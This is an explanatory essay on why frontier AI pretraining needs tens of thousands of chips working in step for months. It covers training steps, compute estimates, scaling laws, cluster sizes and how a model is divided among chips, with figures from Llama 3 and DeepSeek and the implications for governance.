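# Why frontier AI training needs tens of thousands of chips working in step for months, and what this gives governance to act on

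## What happens during a pretraining run?

A large language model is a program that predicts text, and nearly everything it can do comes from its training, which is one long calculation. The first and broadest phase of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text and code (and, in many recent models, images). For a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, pretraining takes so much arithmetic that thousands of specialised processors have to share a single job. People usually summarise that job as "tens of thousands of chips in tight synchrony for months". Those who work on AI governance care about this because a machine of that size should be hard to hide, and a government that knew where it was could measure its use or stop it.

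How far the description holds depends on the mechanics, and those start with a single step of training.

### One training step

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the tokens it has seen to calculate a probability for each possible next token, by multiplying and adding. The adjustable numbers in that calculation are its parameters, or weights. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes in unusual detail, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

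Training works through the text in batches. A batch is the set of tokens that the model processes before its parameters change once. Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many chips, puts the typical size for recent models at 4 to 60 million tokens. One step then goes like this:

1. The tokens of the batch pass through the model's layers, the successive blocks of calculation that make it up, and at each position the model produces its probabilities for the next token. This is the forward pass.
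2. The software compares those probabilities with the token that really came next. The result is an error score, the loss, which is high when the model gave the real token a low probability.
3. Working from the last layer back to the first, the software computes how the loss would change if each parameter rose a little. That is the backward pass, and the full set of answers, one per parameter, is the gradient.
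4. An update rule, the optimiser, moves every parameter a small distance in a direction that should lower the loss.

The optimiser usually uses earlier gradients as well as the latest one. Adam, a very common optimiser, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to decide how far to move that parameter. These averages are the optimiser state, and they carry over from step to step.

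Write $\theta_t$ for the parameters at step $t$, $s_t$ for the optimiser state, $B_t$ for the batch and $L$ for the loss. A step is then

$$g_t = \nabla L(\theta_t; B_t), \qquad (\theta_{t+1}, s_{t+1}) = \mathrm{update}(\theta_t, s_t, g_t).$$

Training steps must run one after another. Step 1,001 requires a gradient computed at the parameters that step 1,000 produced, so it can't start until step 1,000 is finished. Even with unlimited chips, a developer couldn't run the first thousand steps side by side.

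Within a step, however, the work can be divided among chips, because the gradient of a batch is the average of the gradients of its pieces, all computed from the same parameters. One chip can process the pieces in turn and average the results, which Hugging Face calls gradient accumulation, or a thousand chips can process one piece each and average the results. Extra chips therefore shorten each step, up to a point, but they cannot start later steps early.

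The chains of steps are long. Llama 3's large runs used batches of about 16 million tokens, so training on 15.6 trillion tokens took more than 900,000 steps. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a much more recent Chinese model, gives 33 trillion tokens and batches of up to 94.4 million, which makes at least 350,000 steps. That is fewer steps than Llama 3 despite more text, because batch size grew more than the amount of text did. Small models have long chains too. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describes a 2-billion-parameter model that went through 154,391 steps in what Foreman counts as one continuous run.

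Everything the run has learned so far is stored in the current parameters and optimiser state. A copy of these, plus a few bookkeeping items such as the position in the data, is called a checkpoint and is enough to restart the run. Foreman measured a checkpoint for a 20-billion-parameter model at 232 GB.

Faults in one training step carry over into the steps that follow. When Foreman's team tried to train an 80-billion-parameter model, the numbers overflowed within the first 14 steps with three different optimisers, leaving nothing to continue from. The DeepSeek engineers had a milder form of the problem, sudden jumps in the loss. Going back to an earlier state helped only for a while before the jumps returned.

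### Memory and speed

A chip here means a processor built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up the forward and backward passes. Such chips are also called AI accelerators, and Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) are the best-known kind. A chip's memory, which is how much data it can hold at once (in bytes), is easily confused with its speed, which is how many operations it can do per second.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that can have fractional parts. Training compute is the total number of FLOP, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The literature often writes the total as "FLOPs" and the rate as "FLOPS", which has caused a fair amount of confusion.

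The first reason a run needs many chips is memory. According to Hugging Face, each parameter usually takes up 16 bytes during training: 2 for a working copy, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise master copy and 8 for the optimiser state. For 405 billion parameters, that comes to 6,480 GB. Nvidia's H100, the chip Meta used for Llama 3, has 80 GB, so the model would fill 81 chips before processing any tokens. Training also needs memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass uses again.

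Meta used up to 16,384 chips, however, most of them to make the run faster. In the main configuration on 16,384 chips, each chip delivered about 400 trillion useful FLOP per second, or 41% of its theoretical peak (its utilisation). The run was a chain of more than 900,000 steps. Dividing its total compute, $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, by the number of steps and then by the combined speed of the chips gives about six seconds per step.

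The figure is only 41% because arithmetic units can work no faster than numbers reach them. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind authors, describes two sources of this limit. On a single chip, performance depends on the balance between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can move data in and out of its own memory. Across many chips, it depends on whether they can exchange data while they calculate.

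### Models that use only part of themselves

Llama 3 405B is a dense model, meaning it uses every parameter to process every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which some layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 such experts in each layer, of which the router picks 6, plus one that processes every token. About 3% of its parameters are active for each token, or 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion.

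The compute a model needs per token depends on its active parameters, while the memory it needs depends on its total parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, an older and smaller model that needs the memory of a 47-billion-parameter model but the arithmetic of a 13-billion-parameter one. Total parameter counts are therefore a poor guide to compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about four times as many parameters as Llama 3 405B but, judging by active parameters alone, needs roughly an eighth of the arithmetic per token.

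Mixture-of-experts training offers a small exception to the rule that each step needs the latest parameters. To deal with jumps in the loss, DeepSeek's engineers had the router make its choices with parameters from some steps back, while the rest of the model used the current ones. This made training more stable. It also added about 20% to the running time, so they used it only for a period after each jump, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports no drop in performance from it. This is far from running steps in parallel and involves only one small component, but it suggests that engineers can relax the standard algorithm's dependence on the very latest parameters, at least in places.

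### What comes after pretraining

A freshly pretrained model can continue a text, but it doesn't reliably follow instructions. Developers turn it into an assistant in post-training, mainly through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is more training of the kind described above, on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a scoring system grades them, and the updates make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

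The boundary between pretraining and post-training is not perfectly sharp. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes a "mid-training" stage between them, for skills such as handling very long documents. Post-training also need not be a single sequence of steps. For DeepSeek-V4, the developers trained separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, each by fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and then trained one model to imitate them all. The claim that training needs tens of thousands of chips is about pretraining. Reinforcement learning, a growing part of frontier model development, makes different demands on hardware.

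### Clusters and runs

A cluster is a building full of repeated units. In Llama 3's, eight chips sit in a server, joined by very fast links. Two servers make a rack, with a network switch at the top. More switches join 192 racks into a pod of 3,072 chips, and a final layer of switches joins eight pods, all in the same building, into a cluster of about 24,000 chips.

Meta used no more than 16,384 of those chips for the pretraining run, according to a footnote in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, so about a third of the cluster was never part of it. Press reports often give the size of a cluster as if it were the size of the run.

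In 2024, for example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that the company was training its Llama 4 models on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s. The Tom's Hardware headline *Meta is using more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 AI GPUs to train* presented the size of the cluster as the number of chips training the model. The following April, Meta said that it had used 32,000 chips to train Behemoth, the largest model in the family. Both numbers can be true, because a cluster of 100,000 chips can run several jobs at once and Meta was developing at least three Llama 4 models. But anyone who took the headline figure as the size of one run would have overestimated it about threefold.

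The gap has probably widened since, because sites have grown so much. As of late May 2026, the largest data center observed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing for AI, was Meta's Prometheus, at about 760,000 H100-equivalents (a unit of computing power in which newer chips count as more than one). That is more than twenty times the chips that Meta gave to Behemoth. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs a month on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. This figure illustrates the site's capacity rather than its likely use. Lee argues that larger sites let developers do more experiments as well as larger final runs. Running finished models for customers also competes for the same chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users*.

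For anyone who wants to infer a training run from the outside, then, a very large building shows that a very large run is possible there. It doesn't show that one is going on. (The inference can also fail in the other direction, if a developer connects several sites for one run.)

### Four claims in one

"Tens of thousands of chips in tight synchrony for months" combines several claims that rest on different facts. Better chips or algorithms could weaken one without affecting the others.

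- Many chips. This follows from the total amount of arithmetic and the speed of a single chip. The two counts above that refer to actual runs, 16,384 and 32,000, fit the phrase, the first of them only just.
- In step. This comes from the chain. If every step needs the pooled gradient of the one before, then all the chips have to finish a step before any of them can properly begin the next.
- For months. GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, on the figures that Lee uses. Duration is partly a choice, since a developer can trade chips against time within limits.
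- Close together. The phrase leaves this one unspoken, but most people who use it assume it. Llama 3's chips shared a building because they had to exchange a great deal of data every six seconds or so, and whether they would have had to share one under a different training method is an engineering question with a changing answer.

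## Why does a frontier run need so many chips?

In 2017, the researchers who introduced the Transformer, the design behind almost all large language models since, trained it on 8 chips in 12 hours. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* compares this with the training of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which took about 16,000 chips and around two months. The number of chips a run needs is the total arithmetic divided by the arithmetic one chip can do in the time available.

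### Six operations per parameter per token

The usual estimate of the total is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $N$ is the number of parameters (active parameters, for a mixture of experts) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reached it by counting the operations in a Transformer.

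Nearly all of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying matrices of parameters by the numbers that represent each token. For each token, the chip uses each parameter once, multiplying it by an incoming number and adding the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so the forward pass of a model with $N$ parameters takes about $2N$ FLOP per token.

The backward pass costs about twice as much, because at every layer the chip has to work out two things, each as expensive as the forward multiplication. One is how the loss depends on the layer's parameters, which is what the optimiser needs. The other is how the loss depends on the layer's inputs, which the previous layer needs before it can do its own share. So the backward pass adds $4N$, for a total of $6N$ per token. (The optimiser's own arithmetic hardly matters, since it happens once per step and a step covers millions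 of tokens.)

The estimate leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the ones before it. The omitted part grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan and colleagues' count, it adds about 4% for Llama 3.1 405B on the 8,192-token sequences that Meta used in the main stage, and about two-thirds on the 131,072-token sequences of a later stage. The formula therefore works well for most of pretraining but gives too low a figure for training on very long documents.

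Authors also differ over what counts as a parameter. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, mainly the table that turns each token into numbers, while later work usually counts all parameters. The table makes up about half a percent of Llama 3.1 405B, but it can be a large share of the small models researchers use for experiments.

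For Llama 3.1 405B, 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion comes to $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the same figure that Meta reports.

### From operations to chips

The rest is

$$\text{chips} = \frac{C}{\text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}}$$

An H100 peaks at about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic Meta used. At 40% utilisation, one H100 would take about 3,000 years to do the job, and 16,384 would take about 68 days. The real run must have differed somewhat, since machines fail and Meta used only 8,192 chips for one stage, but the estimate is consistent with the "around two months" in Epoch's account.

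Utilisation is the least certain input, and it changes with the number of chips. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta reports 43% utilisation on 8,192 chips and 41% on 16,384. At those rates, the whole run would take about 125 days on 8,192 chips and 67 days on 16,384, slightly more than half as long. Meta kept the batch size the same, so doubling the number of copies of the model halved the number of sequences each copy processed per step.

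More recent figures come from MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that measures how quickly a system can train a model to a set quality. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA skaliert bis 10.240 GPUs und Google hält Schritt* reports results for a test based on DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model. Going from 256 to 1,024 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips made training 3.9 times as fast, close to the ideal of 4. Going from 8,192 to 10,240 of the older GB300 chips, a 25% increase, made training only 11% faster. Benchmark runs are far smaller than real pretraining runs, so I wouldn't apply the second figure to them directly, but it shows that the last few thousand chips can contribute much less than the first few thousand.

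Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a three-month run could keep utilisation good up to about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP with the techniques of the time. Beyond that, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic, and utilisation collapses. By the formula above, a run at this limit would need roughly six million H100s, so the limit is far above any run whose size is public.

### Why developers want so much compute

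Developers make $N$ and $D$ large because larger values have kept producing better models, and fairly predictably. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found in 2020 that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. For compute, their exponent was about 0.05:

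$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. Frontier runs multiply in size because a developer has to multiply the compute each time to get the same improvement from one model to the next.

The 2020 paper also gave advice, since superseded, on how to use more compute. With ten times the compute, it recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers broadly followed this advice for two years, building models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens.

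Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to check this. In one of their methods they fixed the compute and varied the size of the model. Small models did badly because they were too small, very large ones did badly because the budget ran out before they had seen enough text, and the best result lay in between. They summarised the trade-off as

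$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $E$ is a floor set by the unpredictability of text, and the other two terms are the penalties for a finite model and finite data. The capital letters and exponents are constants fitted to the experiments. Enlarging the model shrinks one penalty but not the other, so it is better to increase both model size and data. Three different methods gave the same result, that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion.

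DeepMind then tested the prediction by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion against 280 billion) but was trained on more than four times as many tokens (1.4 trillion), and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the preset schedule that normally shrinks the size of the updates over a run. The 2020 experiments used the same schedule for every model, and some results were taken partway through, while the updates were still large. This made training on less data look worse than it was.

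Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the standard rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, meaning the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the 20 as an empirical calibration rather than something that falls neatly out of the fitted formula. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, other teams have confirmed that data and parameters should grow together, though one of them found that better data lowers the best ratio. Putting $D = 20N$ into the compute formula gives

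$$C \approx 6N \times 20N = 120N^2$$

so a model with twice the parameters needs four times the compute.

Meta fitted its own scaling law for Llama 3, using runs of at most $10^{22}$ FLOP, and extrapolated it to almost four thousand times as much compute. For Meta's budget, the law gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, or about 41 tokens per parameter, and Meta trained a model very close to that. It also used the small runs to forecast the large model's score on a benchmark of science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. Forecasts like this make it less risky to commit 16,000 chips to one job for months.

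Meta set its compute budget first and chose the model size to fit it. Hoffmann and colleagues describe this as the normal case, in which a developer knows how many chips it has and for how long, then decides what to train on them. "Need" is therefore slightly misleading. More compute gives a better model at every scale anyone has reported, so a frontier developer tends to use as many chips as it can get and afford.

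### Cheap to use, expensive to train

Compute-optimal training minimises the cost of training alone. A popular model also has to answer requests, at about $2N$ FLOP per token, since use requires only the forward pass. If $T$ is the number of tokens it processes over its working life, the total is

$$C_{\text{life}} \approx 6ND + 2NT$$

Once $T$ reaches three times $D$, use has taken as much compute as training did. A smaller model needs less compute for each token it processes in use, and a developer can make up for its smaller size by training it on more text than the 20-to-1 rule suggests. This is called overtraining.

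Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* that a developer expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model on more text. They also trained 47 models and found that extra text kept helping up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though the gains at such ratios were smaller than one would predict from models trained at ordinary ratios.

The case for overtraining gets stronger if the model makes many attempts at each problem. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fixed the compute available for answering as well as for training. The compute a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one attempt, for example, gives a 7-billion-parameter model ten. Their best models were far smaller, and trained on far more text per parameter, than the Chinchilla rule recommends. I'd treat this as only suggestive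 for frontier models, because all their test models had fewer than a billion parameters. Their measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which is useful in practice only when there is a way to pick out the correct attempt.

Overtraining raises the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, and so the number of chips. But the most heavily overtrained models are small and don't need a large cluster. Alibaba trained Qwen2-0.5B on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times the compute-optimal amount for that model according to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026), yet this took only about a thousandth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta overtrained its smaller Llama 3 models and kept the flagship close to the optimum. The supply of useful text also limits how far anyone can overtrain a model.

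### A strong model on 2,048 chips

The best-documented challenge to "tens of thousands" is DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek-AI pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives

$$6 \times (3.7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.48 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

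or less than a tenth of Llama 3.1 405B. The number of tokens is almost the same in both cases. Nearly the whole difference comes from the active parameters.

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China under American export limits. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 in these kinds of arithmetic but slower links between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model was comparable to leading closed models of the time, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

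Each chip delivered about $3.4 \times 10^{14}$ useful FLOP per second, counting only the operations in $6ND$. That is a little less than Meta got from an H100, even though DeepSeek did part of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Numbers with fewer bits also take up less memory, but they are less precise, and rounding errors can build up and spoil the training. DeepSeek's engineers report that they were the first to show that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model. Their utilisation was only about 17% when measured against the 8-bit peak.

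In defence of the larger number, the DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report states that the 2.664 million chip-hours exclude earlier research and trial runs. DeepSeek-V3 also came out well after the first models of its class, and the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls over time. Neither point changes the number of chips used in the run, which was about a tenth of what "tens of thousands" implies.

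DeepSeek's 2026 model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. At the speed per chip that DeepSeek achieved in 2024, a two-month run of that size would need about 5,500 H800s. A developer can therefore train a strong model on a few thousand chips, and the claim that training needs tens of thousands can only be true of the largest runs.

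### The largest runs

As of September 2025, Epoch AI's largest published estimate for training a single model was $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, about thirteen times the compute used for Llama 3.1 405B. The number of chips needed depends heavily on the type of chip. Those in Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems peak at about $5 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, five times the H100's peak in 16-bit arithmetic. The table shows the resulting chip counts for runs of 90 and 180 days.

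| Chip and arithmetic | Assumed utilisation | Chips for 90 days | Chips for 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 161,000 | 80,000 |
| GB300, 8-bit | 20% | 64,000 | 32,000 |
| GB300, 8-bit | 40% | 32,000 | 16,000 |

The 20% row reflects DeepSeek's experience with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles a chip's theoretical peak speed but not necessarily its useful speed. Even so, a run that would have taken more than a hundred thousand H100s needs only tens of thousands of newer chips, so a chip count means little unless the type of chip is also given.

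The largest sites of late 2026 far exceed these numbers. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still listed SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest. Hardwareluxx reports that it has 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips, which would be about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had projected 1.1 million from July, and the difference is within its stated margin of error for the top sites. On Epoch's lower figure, the whole site could complete a run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in one to two weeks at 20% to 40% utilisation. In 90 days it could complete a run roughly seven to fourteen times as large, if its owner used every chip for a single job and the network could support it.

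It is not publicly known whether anyone has done something like that. No developer appears to have disclosed the training compute of a closed frontier model (one whose parameters the developer keeps to itself) released in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a catalogue of its research that runs to late November, lists no estimate for one. The largest MLPerf entries used 10,240 GB300s from Nvidia and 8,192 of Google's TPU7x chips, but those are only the sizes the companies chose to submit to a benchmark. Meta's figure of 32,000 chips for Behemoth is firmer, but it dates from 2025.

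As with Llama 4, the size of a site is a poor guide to the size of a run. In March 2026, Epoch researchers used evidence from the stock market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to argue that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). The rest goes to things like experiments and runs that never become products.

### More chips, better chips, longer runs

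The trend gives some idea of how large the biggest runs might be. Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts, using models that were among the ten largest of their time by that measure.

| Source of growth | Increase per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | about 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | about 27% |

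The shares are calculated here from the logarithms of Epoch's median growth rates, since the three factors multiply. Training compute grew about 4.2-fold per year, a bit more than the product of the three factors, because Epoch doesn't have all three numbers for every model. Utilisation improved by perhaps 10% a year, based on data from only 22 models, and Epoch left it out of the breakdown.

Developers have used more chips every year, even as chips have become faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, through both more chips and better ones.

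A year of 4.2-fold growth would take training compute from $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to about $2 \times 10^{27}$. A 90-day run of that size on GB300s in 8-bit arithmetic would need between 135,000 and 270,000 chips, depending on utilisation. This extrapolation could easily be off by a factor of several, particularly if developers have shifted compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

Longer runs can't supply a third of the growth forever, because hardware and methods go out of date quickly. If run length stopped growing and chips kept improving at the same rate, the number of chips per run would have to triple every year to keep compute on trend. Two years of tripling from Behemoth's 32,000 chips in 2025 would bring the number to almost 300,000.

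## How is one model divided among thousands of chips?

Memory sets the minimum number of chips. The parameters, gradients and optimiser state of Llama 3.1 405B would fill 81 H100s, and the activations (the intermediate results of the forward pass) need further memory. Nvidia's report on its training software, *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), estimates that the activations take about 5,575 GB for this model on 8,000-token text. It also counts 4 bytes per gradient, where the 81-chip figure counts 2, so its total is about 12,865 GB, or 161 H100s.

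A model can't use all of a chip's memory, either. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, by Meta's engineers Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025), reports that an H100 has only about 60 GB available in practice, and that the communication software took up about 10 GB in early Llama 4 experiments. At 60 GB per chip, Nvidia's total would need about 215 chips. Throwing away most of the activations and computing them again during the backward pass saves memory but requires 33% more computation, according to *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019).

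So a few hundred chips can hold the model, and Meta used the rest of its 16,384 to train it faster. Engineers can divide a run among that many chips in several ways. All of them require the chips to send each other data, but they differ greatly in how much data the chips send, how often they send it, and whether the next calculation has to wait for it.

### Dividing the batch

The simplest method is data parallelism. Every chip holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and processes its own share of the batch. The replicas work independently until the end of the backward pass, then add up their gradients, and each receives the total. This operation, called an all-reduce, happens only once per step in plain data parallelism.

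A common way to carry it out is to arrange the chips in a ring and cut the gradient into as many pieces as there are chips. Each chip sends a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. Once every piece has gone round, each chip holds one finished piece of the total. The finished pieces then travel round the ring a second time so that every chip gets all of them. Mehta (2026), in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*, gives the cost:

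$$\text{bytes each chip sends} = 2 \times \frac{N-1}{N} \times G$$

where $N$ is the number of chips in the ring and $G$ is the size of the gradient in bytes. With more than a handful of chips this is close to $2G$, however many there are. A ring of a thousand chips costs each member hardly more traffic than a ring of ten (although the data make more hops, so delays add up).

Plain data parallelism is limited by memory, since every chip needs room for the whole model. Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft found that it failed above 1.4 billion parameters on the 32 GB chips of 2019. They also noticed that much of the memory was wasted because every replica stored identical optimiser states. Their method, now usually called sharded data parallelism, makes each chip responsible for only a slice of the training state.

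Slicing the optimiser state cuts memory use about fourfold, and slicing the gradients as well brings the total reduction to about eightfold. Neither adds traffic, because after the first trip round the ring each chip already has the finished gradient for its own slice. It can update those parameters, and the second trip can then deliver updated parameters instead of gradients.

Slicing the parameters too divides the memory needed per chip by the number of chips, but each chip must then fetch every layer's parameters from the others before using them, once in the forward pass and again in the backward pass, which adds 50% to the traffic. For a 70-billion-parameter model on eight chips, Mehta calculates that full slicing reduces memory from 1,120 to 140 GB per chip and raises traffic from 245 to 368 GB per step. Because the order of the layers is fixed, the software can fetch the next layer's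 parameters while the chip works on the current layer, so the chip need not sit idle waiting for them.

Slicing solves the memory problem, but it would not have been enough on its own to train Llama 3.1 405B efficiently across 16,384 chips. Each batch of 16 million tokens consisted of 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, so seven chips in eight would have had no sequence to work on. Each chip would also have had to handle the full 810 GB of 16-bit parameters twice, and the same volume of gradients once, in every step. This would have taken about 49 seconds over each chip's 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, while a real step took about six.

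### Dividing the model

Tensor parallelism splits the matrix multiplications inside a layer. Eight chips can each take an eighth of a parameter matrix and do an eighth of the multiplication, but each then has only a partial result, and the next calculation can't start until the chips have combined these results. In the usual arrangement, they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

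Foreman calls tensor parallelism "chatty" and advises keeping it within one server. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used it to split the layers of a 40-billion-parameter model across two servers, they got less than 5% of the chips' peak speed.

Engineers can avoid some of the waiting by having chips compute while data is still arriving. Si and colleagues cut the data into chunks, so that a chip can start multiplying as soon as it receives the first one. In a test on one server, this made the whole operation 1.57 times as fast. The method works best where the links are fast, because a chip still has to wait if it finishes one chunk before the next arrives.

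Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers, in order, among groups of chips called stages. Each stage sends its activations to the next in the forward pass, and the corresponding gradients come back in the backward pass. This takes far fewer messages than tensor parallelism, because data travel only between stages. A stage can't start on a sequence until the previous stage has finished with it, but it can work on a different sequence while it waits. So each replica cuts its share of the batch into small portions, called micro-batches, and sends them through the stages one after another.

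There is still some idle time at the start of a step, when the last stages have nothing to do yet, and at the end, when the first stages have run out of work. Engineers call this the pipeline bubble. Relative to working time, its size is

$$\frac{P-1}{V \times M}$$

where $P$ is the number of chips in the pipeline, $M$ the number of micro-batches and $V$ the number of separate blocks of layers each chip holds. Llama 3's pipelines had 16 stages, and each replica processed 16 sequences per step. If every micro-batch was one sequence and each chip held one unbroken block of layers, the chips would have idled for almost as long as they worked (15/16). Meta therefore gave each chip several smaller blocks from different depths of the model. With eight blocks of one layer each, the figure would be 12%, at the price of eight times as many messages.

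This may explain why Meta lost a little efficiency when it went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips and each replica's share of the batch fell from 32 sequences to 16. On the assumptions above, the bubble grows from 6% to 12% of working time, which would lower utilisation from 43% to about 41%, as Meta found. Meta doesn't give the number of blocks, so the close match could be luck, but it does attribute the drop to the smaller share of the batch.

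The pipeline even seems to have influenced the model's design. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, two fewer than the 128 needed to give each of 16 stages eight layers. Meta took one layer off the first stage and one off the last because those two also convert between tokens and numbers.

For very long texts, the activations of even a single sequence take up too much memory, so engineers split the sequence across chips, a method called context parallelism. Chips can process most of a layer token by token without exchanging data. But in attention, each token draws on the ones before it, so the chips must first collect numbers called "keys" and "values" for the whole sequence. Meta used context parallelism only in the late stage of Llama 3's training, on sequences of 131,072 tokens. It cut each sequence into 32 chunks and gave every chip one chunk from the earlier half and a matching one from the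 later half. This balanced the work, because later tokens draw on more of the sequence and take more computation.

In Meta's version, the attention computation starts only after the data arrives. The delay turned out to be tolerable because the computation grows with the square of the sequence length, while the data traffic grows only in proportion to it.

### Experts on different chips

Mixture-of-experts models can also be divided by expert parallelism, which puts different experts on different chips. In each layer with experts, the chips send each token to the chips that hold its chosen experts, which then send the results back. The next layer can't start until those results return. In both exchanges, any chip in the group may need to send data to any other. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers, so a forward pass involves 116 exchanges, and the backward pass involves another 116.

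Mixture-of-experts models move more data between chips for each calculation than dense models do. Developers have to spread the experts over many chips, but each token uses only a few of them, so each chip has less calculation to do while data are in transit. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, expert traffic for DeepSeek-V3 before optimisation took about 20% of training time when it stayed on the fast links within a rack, and 40% to 60% when it had to cross between servers.

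Nvidia also timed the sending half of one exchange with standard software. The H100s in this test were in servers of eight, while fast links join up to 72 chips in each GB200 rack.

| Chips sharing the experts | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.3 ms | 0.7 ms |
| 16 | 5.8 ms | 0.7 ms |
| 64 | 9.2 ms | 0.9 ms |

On the H100s, the time more than quadruples once the group is too large for a single server. On the GB200s, it barely changes because 64 chips still fit in one rack.

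Better software can make up for much of this. Nvidia's engineers reduced the time H100s spend waiting on expert traffic to under 5% of each step by running the forward pass of one micro-batch alongside the backward pass of another, so that one calculates while the other sends. However, they had to reserve some of each chip's arithmetic units for handling messages, which made the matrix multiplications about 20% less efficient. Nvidia has an interest in making the problem look large, because it sells the racks that reduce it, but the timings in the table come with enough detail for others to check.

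### How the divisions fit together

Large runs use several of these methods at once, one inside another. In the main stage of Llama 3's pretraining, the layout was

$$8\ \text{(tensor)} \times 16\ \text{(pipeline)} \times 128\ \text{(data)} = 16{,}384\ \text{chips}$$

Each group of eight chips that shared a layer was one server. Sixteen servers formed a pipeline, which held one replica of the model on 128 chips. There were 128 replicas, for a total of 16,384 chips. In the long-text stage, Meta added 16-way context parallelism and reduced the number of replicas to 8, which kept the total at 16,384.

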